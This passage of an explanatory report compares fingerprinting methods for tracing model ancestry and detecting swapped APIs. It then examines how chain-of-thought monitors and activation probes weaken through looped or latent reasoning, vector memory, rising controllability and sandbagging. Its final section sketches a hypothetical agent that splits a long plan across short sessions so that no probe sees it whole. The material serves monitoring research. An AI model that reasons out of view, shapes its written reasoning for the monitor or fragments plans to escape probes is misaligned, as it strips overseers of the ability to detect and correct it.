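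Publishing the tables would reveal information about the weights, so HuRef converts the tables into a picture of a dog. Similar pictures suggest a shared base model. In a test with 72 people, about 95% of the answers were correct.

### Comparing activations

*REEF* (2024) introduced a fingerprint that runs the same inputs through two models and compares their activations by centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, it subtracts the average activation and then multiplies every pair of activation vectors, which gives a table K for one model and L for the other. The score is

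CKA = S(K, L) / √(S(K, K) × S(L, L)),

where S multiplies two tables entry by entry and adds up the results.

Suppose one model represents three inputs as −1, 0 and 1, and another represents them as (0, −2), (0, 0) and (0, 2). The dot products between inputs in the second model are four times those in the first, so the CKA is 1. A third model that represents the inputs as 1, −2 and 1 has a CKA of 0 with the first. Because CKA ignores rotation and overall scale, a REEF score can survive changes that would break a frozen probe. CKA can also compare models of different widths.

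However, unrelated models also get high scores. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons. The first is statistical. REEF uses 200 inputs, far fewer than the thousands of numbers in each activation vector. With n inputs and d numbers per vector, even random, unrelated activations have a CKA of roughly d/(d + n), because each vector's product with itself dominates the table of products that CKA compares. For n = 200 and d = 8,192 this gives 0.976, the same value Tang and colleagues measured. A corrected formula lowers it to 0.001.

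The second reason is that models trained on similar text learn similar representations. With the corrected formula, seven independently trained models still had an average CKA of 0.69 with one another, compared with 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights. One small Qwen3 base model was closer to an unrelated Qwen2.5 model than to its own chat version.

### Further training and pruning

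Tang and colleagues tested these fingerprints on descendants of Llama-2-7B. The table shows each descendant's similarity to the original model. The last three models come from structured pruning, which removes whole parts of a network, such as neurons and layers.

| Descendant | Change | Plain weight cosine | HuRef | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million tokens of training | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
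| WizardMath | 1.8 billion tokens | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion tokens | 0.928 | 0.463 | 0.999 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion tokens | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.995 |
| Llemma | 700 billion tokens | 0.508 | 0.016 | 0.998 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | Pruned | 0.030 | 0.572 | 0.631 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | Pruned | 0.023 | 0.450 | 0.674 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B, chat | Pruned, then trained further | 0.022 | 0.289 | 0.424 |

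Under further training, the plain cosine similarity falls gradually. HuRef's similarity score falls much faster, perhaps because errors compound when it multiplies matrices. If each of four matrices had a cosine of 0.9 with the original and their errors were independent, the product's cosine would be only about 0.9⁴, or 0.66. Tang and colleagues' version of HuRef also uses only rare tokens and the last two layers, so its input may have changed more than the average weight.

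Structured pruning makes the plain cosine score fail at once, because the remaining weights no longer line up with the old ones. HuRef's score partly survives because its tables keep the same shape.

A HuRef score of 0.463 falls short of the 0.5 that Tang and colleagues require, but unrelated models averaged only 0.003 in their tests. If unrelated pairs rarely score close to 0.1, lowering the threshold to 0.1 would identify Chinese-Llama-2 and every pruned model, though not CodeLlama or Llemma.

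REEF has the opposite problem. Its scores hardly fall under further training, but unrelated models also scored high, averaging 0.73. In a larger test with a threshold of 0.5, REEF matched all 98 related pairs but also all 672 unrelated ones. After pruning, five of six descendants scored between 0.42 and 0.67, lower than a typical unrelated model. The sixth scored 0.999, which is hard to explain because the model it came from scored only 0.674.

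Two newer methods did better. One is *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which first uses the embeddings to work out how a suspect model's coordinates correspond to the original's, including any reordering or change of sign. It then applies a corrected CKA to each layer's query and key matrices. On 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, AWM separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.957 for HuRef and 0.778 for REEF. The related pairs included models with up to 5.5 trillion tokens of further training.

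Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, measures how much each layer changes the residual stream. If h(l) is the vector that enters layer l, the main quantity is

|h(l + 1) − h(l)| / |h(l)|.

TrFP also records how this ratio changes from one layer to the next and how far the vector has moved since the embedding. All three measures are based on lengths, so rotating the activations doesn't change them. In the larger test, TrFP classified all 770 pairs correctly at a threshold of 0.5. Its scores stayed above 0.999 after further training and above 0.88 after pruning. They were lowest, about 0.8, after merging, which combines the weights of several models.

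### Planted triggers

An owner can also plant a fingerprint before releasing a model. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a method that fine-tunes the model to give chosen answers to secret prompts. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the secret prompts and calculates the share that produce the planted answers. The owner needs access only to the model's text output. According to the paper, the fingerprint persists even after extensive fine-tuning.

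Instructional Fingerprinting did less well in later tests. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tried it on 48 modified descendants of six base models and got the planted answer 52.1% of the time. A similar method, Chain & Hash, reached 58.3%. In *CTCC* (2025), Instructional Fingerprinting's success rate fell to 0% after 20% pruning with either of two pruning strategies.

A planted answer can disappear abruptly because the model either produces it or doesn't. Suppose a model always picks its most probable token and gives the first token of the planted answer a probability of 0.9. If an update lowers this to 0.6, the answer still appears. If the probability falls to 0.3 and another token reaches 0.4, the model picks that token instead. The owner sees no warning in the text before the answer disappears, although token probabilities, where available, would show the decline.

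Other planted fingerprints last longer. *EverTracer* (2025) found that Chain & Hash held up fairly consistently under four kinds of pruning, while most of the other methods it compared did much worse. The fingerprints in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) still worked after quantisation, and most survived fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations.

### Noticing a swapped model

A customer who suspects a swap can compare answers from the provider with answers from a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a statistical test of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

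MMD² = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the provider's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same character. It then shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the MMD each time. If the original MMD is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the models probably differ.

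*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's choice of tools, counting two choices as similar only if identical. MMD² then equals the sum of the squared differences between the two models' choice rates. If the trusted model chooses a search tool 70% of the time and a calculator 30%, and the provider's model chooses each 50% of the time, MMD² is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

A partial swap is much harder to detect. If the provider sends only 10% of requests to the other model, the rates become 68% and 32%, and MMD² falls to 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008. This is a hundredth of the earlier value, so the customer would need roughly 100 times as many samples.

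For each prompt, the rank-based uniformity test instead draws one answer from the provider and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then ranks the provider's answer among them using the local model's probabilities (*DiFR*, 2025). If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which introduced the test, found that neither the test nor two alternatives, including MMD, could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Missing this change may matter little to someone worried about a frozen monitor, since 8-bit quantisation also barely affected Duan's probes.

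Honest providers run the same model with different hardware, software and sampling settings, so a test sensitive enough to react to any difference would accuse some of them. To avoid this, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) first adjusts for differences in temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. It then counts the answers that remain very unlikely under the trusted model, and compares that count with the counts from a range of legitimate set-ups. The test met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest services it was tried on. It could detect a different model answering 10% of requests by sending a few hundred requests, at a cost of cents.

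### How the types compare

Shao and colleagues built the broadest comparison, LeaFBench, from 149 versions of seven base models. The table gives their AUROC scores for telling descendants from unrelated models, unless a cell or row is marked otherwise. A dash marks a combination that appears to have no published result.

| Change | HuRef | REEF | Planted triggers | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
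| Fine-tuning | 0.984 | 0.843 | Mostly kept in *Prompt2Fingerprint* | 0.505 |
| Quantisation | 1.000 | 0.851 | Kept in *Prompt2Fingerprint* | 0.589 |
| Merging | 0.985 | 0.936 | Varies by method | 0.568 |
| Distillation, student built on the source model | 1.000 | 0.843 | — | 0.561 |
| Structured pruning | Similarity 0.29 to 0.57 | Similarity mostly 0.42 to 0.67 | 0% for Instructional Fingerprinting at the 20% level | — |
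| Dense model to mixture of experts | Only in AWM's mixed test: 0.957 | Only in AWM's mixed test: 0.778 | — | — |
| New attention mechanism | — | — | — | — |
| Several residual streams | — | — | — | — |
| Descendants detected across mixed changes | 94.3% | 63.4% | 52.1% for Instructional Fingerprinting | 35.6% |

In the last row, the figures for HuRef, REEF and Model Equality Testing are LeaFBench results at a 1% false-positive rate. The figure for planted triggers comes from the separate test on 48 descendants.

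HuRef has a near-perfect AUROC on the fine-tuned models in LeaFBench but performs far worse on CodeLlama. The likely reason is that CodeLlama was trained on 500 billion additional tokens, probably far more than most of the popular community models in LeaFBench.

Model Equality Testing checks whether two models behave identically. Fine-tuning is supposed to change a model's answers, so the test should treat a fine-tuned model as different from the original. This makes it unsuitable for tracing ancestry, and it did little better than guessing on fine-tuned descendants.

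REEF's accuracy depends heavily on the task. It identified the right base model for all 48 descendants in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, which had only six base families. In LeaFBench, where it had to avoid false matches, it found 63% of descendants. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tested whether methods could find the exact parent of each of 22 models among up to 19 candidates, many of them close relatives. REEF identified the parent of 15 models, and Model Equality Testing identified the parent of 14.

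The paper's own method, BReF, identified all 22. It uses 971 multiple-choice questions, each reworded or reformatted in 13 ways, and measures how these changes affect the probability of each option. It then compares two models on the 25 questions where both models' probabilities change most. BReF requires the probabilities of all four options, which many commercial services don't provide. Even BReF was less accurate at distinguishing related models. Its AUROC was 1.00 for separating parents from models of other families, but 0.90 for separating them from other models of the same family.

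All these results concern ordinary changes to models. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin may try to remove its fingerprint. Shao and colleagues describe this threat as underexplored. A missing fingerprint is therefore weak evidence that a developer trained a model independently.

### Distillation and new architectures

HuRef's perfect score on distilled models shows that it can recognise the model a student started from, not the teacher whose answers it learned from. This is because Shao and colleagues count a model as derived only if it inherits a substantial part of the source's weights. For the distilled Qwen models that Tsatsos studied, HuRef should identify Qwen as the source, although the training data came from DeepSeek's R1.

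Tracing a distilled student's teacher requires other evidence, because the student inherits none of the teacher's weights. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a test that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's. The teacher's owner can also put a hidden statistical pattern into the teacher's answers. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which students learned such a pattern. Because the pattern is passed on through text, the student doesn't need to share the teacher's architecture, and *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) tests one on students from both the teacher's model family and the Llama family.

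The largest gap in the evidence is about models converted to a new architecture. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) lists conversions that developers can make after pre-training, including dense models to mixtures of experts, multi-head to grouped-query attention, grouped-query to latent attention, and full to linear attention. The fingerprint tests cover only the first. AWM is well suited to that conversion because it uses the embeddings and the query and key matrices, while the conversion mainly replaces the feed-forward networks.

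Changing a model's attention mechanism would be a harder test for AWM and HuRef, because it alters or removes matrices these methods use. REEF and TrFP need only activations, so they could still run on a model with new attention. If the model had several residual streams, their users would first have to decide which one to read, as a probe's owner would. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Naive-N0.5-Flash would be good test cases for new attention, because their developers have documented which models they were converted from.

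## Monitors that depend on written reasoning and text memory

Developers often use one language model to monitor another's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. Like other text classifiers, the monitor can still run after a component change, but it works only while the model writes down the steps that matter. Models could stop writing them down suddenly, if developers redesign them to reason or remember in vectors instead of text, or gradually, as models learn to solve harder problems without writing.

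The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

### Why hard problems leave a written trace

A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it writes its next token. Information moves upwards through the layers, so what the model computes for one token at layer 10 can affect later tokens only from layer 11 onwards. A result from the top layer can go back through the layers only if the model writes it as a token.

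Suppose a model has 40 layers, and each step of a calculation takes two layers and depends on the step before. The model can do 20 steps in one pass. A calculation of 100 steps takes five passes, so the model has to write down intermediate results at least four times. Because models learn mainly from human text, they usually write these results in words or notation that people and other models can read.

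Taylor, a researcher at UK AISI, calls this "necessity-based" monitorability. It protects only against harmful actions that take a lot of thought. A model could delete an important file without writing any reasoning first.

GPT-6 Astra still seems to need text for difficult work. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes a test in which OpenAI gave the model extra maths problems to solve during another task. A monitor that read both its reasoning and actions always detected the extra work, but the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant maths.

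In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of test. An intervention test changes the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint, and checks whether the model's reasoning reveals the effect. A process test checks whether the reasoning reveals how the model reached its answer. An outcome-property test checks whether the reasoning reveals something about the result, such as that the model's code cheats on its tests. The owner of a monitor could repeat all three after each model update, much as the owner of a probe re-scores stored prompts.

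### Reasoning between words

Looped transformers let a model do more steps before it writes anything. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, which Raschka describes in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, works as follows:

1. The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through 48 layers, as an ordinary transformer would.
2. It sends the resulting vector back to layer 1 instead of choosing a word. The layers have the same weights as before but receive a different input, so they compute something new.
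3. It makes four passes in total, which amounts to 192 layer steps with the weights of only 48 layers.
4. A small component called an exit gate gives each pass a probability. The model adds these up and takes its output from the pass at which the total reaches a threshold.
5. It converts that output into the next token.

If the threshold is 0.8 and the gate gives the first three passes probabilities of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.3, the running totals are 0.2, 0.55 and 0.85, so the third pass supplies the output. The released code computes all four passes anyway and then selects one.

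In the 100-step calculation, looping the 40 layers four times would allow 80 steps per pass. The model would then have to write down an intermediate result once instead of four times. A reasoning monitor would still receive text, but the text would contain fewer of the steps. A probe could still read the vectors between passes.

A more radical design would feed the model's final vector back in as the next input, instead of a token. The model could then reason for any number of steps without producing a word, and a reasoning monitor would have nothing to read until the answer.

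### Vector memory and weights that change in use

Today's AI agents usually keep notes and exchange messages in text, which a text classifier can scan. Taylor warns that future systems might store memories as vectors or continue to update their weights between sessions.

A text classifier can't read vector memory. A probe might, but developers would first have to train it on stored vectors with known contents. A model update could cause another problem, because the new version might interpret the old version's vectors differently.

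Updating a model's weights while it is in use would leave the text readable but make frozen probes much harder to maintain. Even small nightly shifts in the same direction could double a probe's false-positive rate within days. If each customer's copy learned separately, each copy might need its own probe threshold. Investigators would need the exact weights from the time of an incident to reproduce what the model did.

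### What the experts expect

In May 2026, UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a study of how such changes could weaken human control over AI systems. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature, did their own analysis, and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities. They examined five sources of evidence: a model's behaviour, its written reasoning, its activations and circuits, its memory, and training that makes models more honest. They identified more than twenty ways this evidence could get worse.

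The study rates each problem for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The highest severity grade is for problems that would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. Taylor's summary covers only the highest-rated problems, which include changes in how models store memories and learn.

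Taylor and colleagues are more confident about the overall decline than about any single cause. This can be reasonable when there are many possible causes. If there were twenty independent problems, each with a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be 88%. Real problems are not independent, since a single new architecture could cause several at once, so the true figure could be quite different.

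The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning (reasoning in vectors instead of text) will take over. One technical argument for it is that a vector can hold far more information than a token. A token from DeepSeek V4's vocabulary of 129,280 can carry at most 17 bits, while a vector of 7,168 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 114,688. Most of that space may not be useful, but a model that passes vectors forward doesn't have to compress each step of its reasoning into a single token.

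One argument against replacing written reasoning with vectors is that it slows training. When a model learns from written text, it can process all the tokens at once because they are already known. If each step takes the previous step's vector as input, the model has to compute the steps in order. Looping has a milder version of this problem. Nanbeige's developers found that going beyond two passes brought small gains but slowed training and made it less stable. Developers also read the reasoning to find faults in their models, and they couldn't do that if it were no longer written.

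Small experiments may underestimate how attractive latent designs will become. In tests of Mixture-of-Recursions, which varies the number of loops for each token, an ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size, but the looped design matched and often beat it at larger sizes. In the near future, developers seem more likely to use partial looping, which several have already adopted, than to build models that do all their reasoning in vectors.

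### Losing the text without a redesign

Written reasoning can also become less informative while the architecture stays the same. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

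Researchers tested how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working, measuring difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it.

Suppose five harmful tasks take 2, 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes of thought. A model with a 6-minute limit could do two of them without writing anything for a monitor to read, and one with a 40-minute limit could do four. The real effect is harder to predict, because skill at maths may not carry over to planning a cyberattack, and a model that doesn't need to write may do so anyway.

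The 40-minute figure may also be too high. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives an earlier estimate of about 30 minutes and notes UK AISI's warning that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

OpenAI links this ability to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity:

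perplexity = 2^(average of log₂(1/p)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the logarithms are 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 2, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve models' ability to reason without text. Lower perplexity plausibly helps because human writers skip steps. If a textbook states that 17 × 24 = 408 without showing the working, a model has to do the multiplication internally to predict the answer well. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence and finds a strong correlation between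 base models' perplexity and what their fine-tuned versions can do without written reasoning.

A developer knows a base model's perplexity before fine-tuning begins, so perplexity could provide an early warning for reasoning monitors, much as Duan's predictor does for probes. However, models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and to have different training data, so the correlation alone doesn't establish what causes the improvement.

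### Why Astra's reasoning became less informative

OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's article *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI attributes the decrease to the model's greater capability, not to looping or to training that discouraged the model from revealing its thoughts.

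*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but argues that the drop is too large to fit the earlier trend. It suggests that part of the drop comes from looping and part from pretraining data, which may now contain many examples of AI companies reading their models' reasoning. The paper treats Astra's use of looping as established, though this is still unconfirmed.

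Raschka doubts that looping made Astra's reasoning shorter. He argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and so needs less written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is harder to interpret. His argument explains the shorter reasoning well, but probably not the whole decline in monitorability, because Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths, according to the system card.

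The cause affects what developers can do. If looping is responsible, they could leave it out of the next model, but if better prediction of text is responsible, they would have to give up some capability or find another way to monitor the model. Training two models that are identical except that only one uses looping would help distinguish these explanations.

Trends can also reverse between model generations. OpenAI tracks controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about what its written reasoning should contain. High controllability is a bad sign for monitors because the model may then select what its written reasoning shows. In March, OpenAI reported that controllability was low and fell quickly with more post-training. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, controllability then rose from 1.7% in GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% in Astra. By November,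 OpenAI had concluded that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, can increase controllability.

This decline is gradual in that no single change removes the text, but a monitor can still lose much of its usefulness in one release. Its input also still looks normal afterwards. An operator might not notice that a fluent reasoning log leaves out the important steps, whereas they would notice on the first day if the model had switched entirely to vectors and the log was empty.

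Monitors that read actions provide some protection, and *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that they worked better on Astra than on earlier models. But they are weak when the action itself looks innocent, as when a model deliberately does poorly on a test. Taylor considers probes and other tools that read activations a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

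### Training a model to write more informative reasoning

The owner of a stale probe can retrain the probe, but a reasoning monitor can't recover steps that the model never wrote. The repair has to change the model instead. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information:

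information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty about the output after reading the reasoning.

Suppose a reader thinks an answer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning makes the reader 90% sure, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning supplied 0.53 bits. The method needs no labels. It also avoids training the model against a monitor, which could teach the model to satisfy the monitor without becoming more open.

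Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had been made less informative, one by compression, one by training against a monitor and one by fine-tuning on invented documents. The method improved monitorability in all three. Because these models were damaged deliberately, it is less certain that the method would work on a frontier model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning. It would also have no text to improve in a model that reasons entirely in vectors.

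Prevention may be easier. Taylor recommends that developers keep reasoning and memory in text where possible and avoid training on the most informative sources of evidence. He also wants risk assessments to forecast whether those sources will last, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire".

### Plans outside the model: a hypothetical case

A monitor could lose its input even if the model did not change. In a hypothetical case that some AI safety researchers describe, this happens when developers place the model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools, external memory and a way to call itself repeatedly.

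For instance, an agent might save a 30-step plan to a database. A scheduling program would then start a new session for each step and give the model only that step's instructions. A probe trained to detect long-term plans would run only on activations from 30 short, ordinary requests. Re-testing the probe on stored prompts would not reveal the problem, because the model's weights, activations and scores on those prompts would be unchanged.

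The probe might still detect the plan while the model was writing it, or whenever the model read the whole plan back. The risk of missing it is greater if several models or tools each contribute a part, so that no single model ever processes the whole plan.

Developers would need a separate monitor for the database and the record of tool calls. They would also have to retest their monitors after changing the scaffold, not only after changing the model.
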